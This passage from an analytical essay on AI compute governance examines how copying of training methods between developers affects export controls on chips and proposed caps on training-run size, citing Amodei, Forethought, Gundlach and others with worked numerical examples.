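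When both developers publish their methods, dates can help show who copied whom. DeepSeek described its sparse attention months before Z.ai used it, and Z.ai credits DeepSeek. When the leading developer keeps its methods secret, there is no date to compare. OpenAI or Anthropic may have used something like DeepSeek's compressed attention for a year before the V4 report appeared, or may have copied it from that report.

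## What limits on compute do when followers can copy

A government can limit compute in two main ways. Export controls restrict how many advanced chips another country's companies can buy, and the United States has applied them to China since 2022. A cap on training runs would forbid training any model with more than a set number of FLOP, and several proposed international agreements include one.

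Either limit can hold back discovery, by preventing large enough tests, or execution, by preventing a large enough final run. Copying helps only with discovery. A follower that knows exactly how a method works still needs a large run to get a large gain from it. In the invented example from the first section, a leader that uses the new method with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP with the old method, a threefold gain. A follower with the same recipe and a tenth of the compute gets about a 2.5-fold gain.

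Copying also requires somebody outside the limit to run the tests. Chinese developers under export controls can still learn from American experiments if the results are published or leaked. Under a worldwide cap, nobody can legally run tests above the cap, so followers have no new results at that scale to copy.

### Measuring the gap after both sides adopt a method

By the equation in the first section, a model trained with compute K using the new method matches one trained with compute proportional to K^(β/α) using the old method. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both switch to the new method, matching the leader's model with the old method would take 10^(β/α) times as much compute as matching the follower's.

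| α/β | Example | Tenfold gap, in old-method compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any method with a constant gain | 10 |
| 0.924 | The invented method | 12 |
| 0.75 | A steeper invented method | 21.5 |
| 0.72 | LSTM to transformer | 24 |

The last row uses the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the two designs.

Measured in new-method compute, the gap is tenfold in every row. This is how much more compute the follower needs to catch up, because nobody would use the old method to catch up. Old-method compute measures how much each side gained from the switch. Gundlach and colleagues use the old-method measure when they write that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets.

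Neither figure measures how much worse the follower's model is. On the fitted curves, an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP has a loss 0.19 lower than one trained with 10^22 FLOP. For transformers, the difference is 0.15. The exact values are doubtful because the curves were fitted to far smaller models, but the curves show that a new method can bring the two models' losses closer together even as it widens the gap measured in the compute the old method would need. The transformers' losses are closer together because both are nearer to the irreducible loss.

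### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which lets the developers with the most compute move ahead again.

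Suppose a new capability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and methods become three times as efficient every year. A leader with 10^25 FLOP for its final run can reach the capability after one year, a follower with 10^24 after three years, and a small laboratory with 10^22 after seven. By then the leader can train a model that would have taken more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP at the start.

This simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Getting improvements at the same time amounts to instant copying, but they expect leaders to keep more of their methods private, so that advances spread through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. Released weights let a follower use a model it couldn't have trained.

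Their model also assumes that better algorithms raise performance at every budget, which may not be true of a scale-dependent method. The invented method cuts the compute needed to match a model trained with the old method by two-thirds at 10^25 FLOP and by one-third at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP, it needs more compute than the old method, but a laboratory that small can keep using the old method and lose nothing. Access therefore widens most for capabilities near the frontier, and the developers who benefit are those already fairly close behind. The leader also gets a large gain at the same time, so these followers can match last year's frontier models but not this year's.

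Pilz and colleagues write that followers do catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped them little since. The shrinking difference in loss between the two transformers resembles the approach to a ceiling. However, a small difference in loss can still decide whether a model can do a difficult task, and a small advantage can be worth a lot in direct competition, such as financial trading.

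### Export controls

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's efficiency was no reason to relax export controls on chips. He pointed out that companies use efficiency gains to train better models for the same money, and said American laboratories would soon apply any DeepSeek methods they lacked to multi-billion-dollar runs. If the United States and China know the same methods, the one with more chips stays ahead. Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips, far more than anyone could easily smuggle.

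Amodei also thought V3's low cost was normal. He guessed that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. A model trained a year after its American rivals should then cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was about a factor of two in compute behind those rivals, so even an eightfold saving would have been on trend.

Amodei treats each method as a constant multiplier that turns a $10 million run into a $5 million one and a $100 million run into a $50 million one. His argument doesn't require the gains to depend on scale, because the gap in new-method compute is the same whether or not they do.

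If followers can copy the leader's methods, controls on compute mostly delay them. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold a year. A follower that copied every method immediately, and whose compute stayed at a tenth of the leader's current level, would match the leader's current model in about 20 months. If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, it would take about 10 months. Amodei accepts that a lead may be temporary, but thinks it could become lasting if AI systems help to build their successors.

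His reading would be wrong if copying or distillation let followers match new frontier models with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were three months behind in October 2025 is some evidence that they can, since three months corresponds to only a twofold gap at the growth rates above. But the estimate covers only released models, and a company with a tenth of the total budget may not have a final run ten times smaller. Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies has held up less well, because it relied on the reported 50,000 chips and Liang later gave a much lower figure.

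Anthropic's *2028* (2026) emphasizes discovery more. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in chips also becomes an advantage in methods. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the government also closes two loopholes: Chinese companies' use of smuggled or offshore chips, and distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

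If compute and methods each improve fourfold a year, an 11-fold gap in compute alone gives a lead of about ten months, close to the lower end of that range. A 24-month lead, the upper end, would take a 256-fold gap in compute and efficiency combined, so the followers' methods and data would have to be about 23 times less efficient than the leader's, on top of the compute gap. That could happen only if followers were bad at both copying and discovery. DeepSeek's record is evidence against this, since it developed and tested designs that other companies later copied.

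*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, argues instead that controls may speed up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei denies that controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. Even if Brookings is right that scarcity pushes engineers to find efficient methods, leaders can copy those methods too, and DeepSeek publishes most of its own. Scarcity would give followers a lasting advantage only if they found methods that leaders couldn't use or didn't hear about.

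Sanderson and colleagues make the more modest claim that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop all of it, because some methods help models of any size. Refuting this would require showing that researchers had run out of such methods. The combined gain was smaller in the larger of their two models, which suggests that some of these gains may not last, but it is far from showing that such methods have run out.

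They also expect controls to slow the largest advances, because restricted developers can't validate them. Josephson cites the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, an odd example because DeepSeek validated them while the controls were in force. Copying further weakens this part of the argument, because every developer can use the results of one developer's published test. The argument would be stronger if leaders kept their methods secret and followers couldn't work them out.

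More compute could also help leaders find methods that work in small models. Sanderson and colleagues note that a company with many chips can try far more ideas at small scale and automate the search. A limit on total chips would therefore make a follower less likely to find even methods that take little compute to test.

### Caps on the size of training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a strict limit on training compute: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms.

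The 10^24 FLOP cap would have blocked DeepSeek-V3's final training run, which took about 3.3 times that much compute, but it would have allowed all of V3's published ablations, which fall between the monitoring threshold and the cap. A cap like this mainly blocks execution. If it doesn't restrict the total number of chips, it may even make discovery easier at the scales it allows. A company with 10^26 FLOP of compute could do 100 runs at the maximum size, so it could test methods there directly instead of extrapolating from smaller runs.

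A cap would also make copying more valuable. A leader could no longer use its extra compute for a larger final run, so a follower with enough compute for one run of 10^24 FLOP could match the leader by learning its methods and obtaining equally good data. The leader's remaining advantage would be the discoveries it had kept secret.

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, whether from regulation, energy shortages or a lack of chips, to slow algorithmic progress substantially. They think a method's benefits would grow less and new methods would be harder to find. The first effect follows from scale dependence. Measured against an LSTM, their modern models improve by about 63 percent a year as compute grows, even without new inventions. Under a cap, that improvement would stop once developers reached the maximum size.

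*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly models algorithmic progress as dependent on growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projected spending on compute, it estimates that AI would reach 80 percent reliability on month-long software tasks seven years later than if the trend simply continued. METR has since reported that the length of task AI can do is doubling about every 3.6 months, instead of every seven as the paper assumed, so the paper's dates are probably too late. But this faster progress happened while compute was still growing, so it doesn't test what would happen if that growth slowed.

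The claim about discovery is weaker. For a company under export controls, published results from elsewhere can replace many of its own tests. Under a worldwide cap they can't, but developers could still run small experiments and extrapolate the trends. Gundlach's own comparison of transformers and LSTMs used eight old chips and still found a gain that grew with scale, and Barnett's count of past innovations also suggests that small experiments can be enough. To support Gundlach's expectation, researchers would have to show that valuable methods often look useless at every size below the cap, but such methods wouldn't help anyone who obeyed the cap.

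Forethought argues that a cap would hold better than its supporters assume. The proposal for a 10^24 cap estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, which is one reason it would restrict research as well. Forethought thinks this estimate includes gains that came from larger runs. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, it calculates that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, efficiency doubles about every 13 months.

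If efficiency triples every year, it grows 243-fold in five years. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could then train a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap began. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, it grows about 24-fold, and the largest legal model would be one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

Forethought's slower rate still depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers, without which progress at constant compute would look much slower. But the rate also leaves out better training data. Patel and Han's small-scale measurements began after that switch and included gains from data. If their two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, which is also about 24-fold over five. So a cap would probably still erode, but far more slowly than its supporters fear.

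A cap also wouldn't protect against another invention as important as the transformer. On Gundlach's curves, a transformer needs about 1,200 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^24 FLOP. Had such a cap existed in 2017, the inventors could still have found the transformer, because the training runs in their paper were far below the limit. Developers could also have used most of its advantage within the limit. Scale dependence makes a cap effective against the extra gains that come from growing compute, but a cap is much less effective against a method whose gain is already large at the permitted size. If researchers regularly find such methods in small experiments, the case for restricting research as well becomes stronger again.

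Forethought is more pessimistic about plans that would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. One such plan, the policy scenario *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. If a method's gain grew as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would increase almost 50-fold over that range. A gain of 1.05 at 10^26 FLOP, too small to notice in an ordinary test, would become about 50 at 10^32. Even a careless team that tried the method would see the improvement, and once one team published it, everyone with a large cluster could use it.

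This argument assumes that people with large clusters would be free to try new methods. If small experiments were a poor guide to which methods work at 10^32 FLOP, only the owners of a few enormous clusters could find those methods, and a regulator could monitor what they ran. Slowing algorithmic progress might then be easier than Forethought expects. But if small experiments can reveal how a method's gains change with scale, researchers could find the methods on hardware that nobody monitors, and the owners of the large clusters would only have to copy them.
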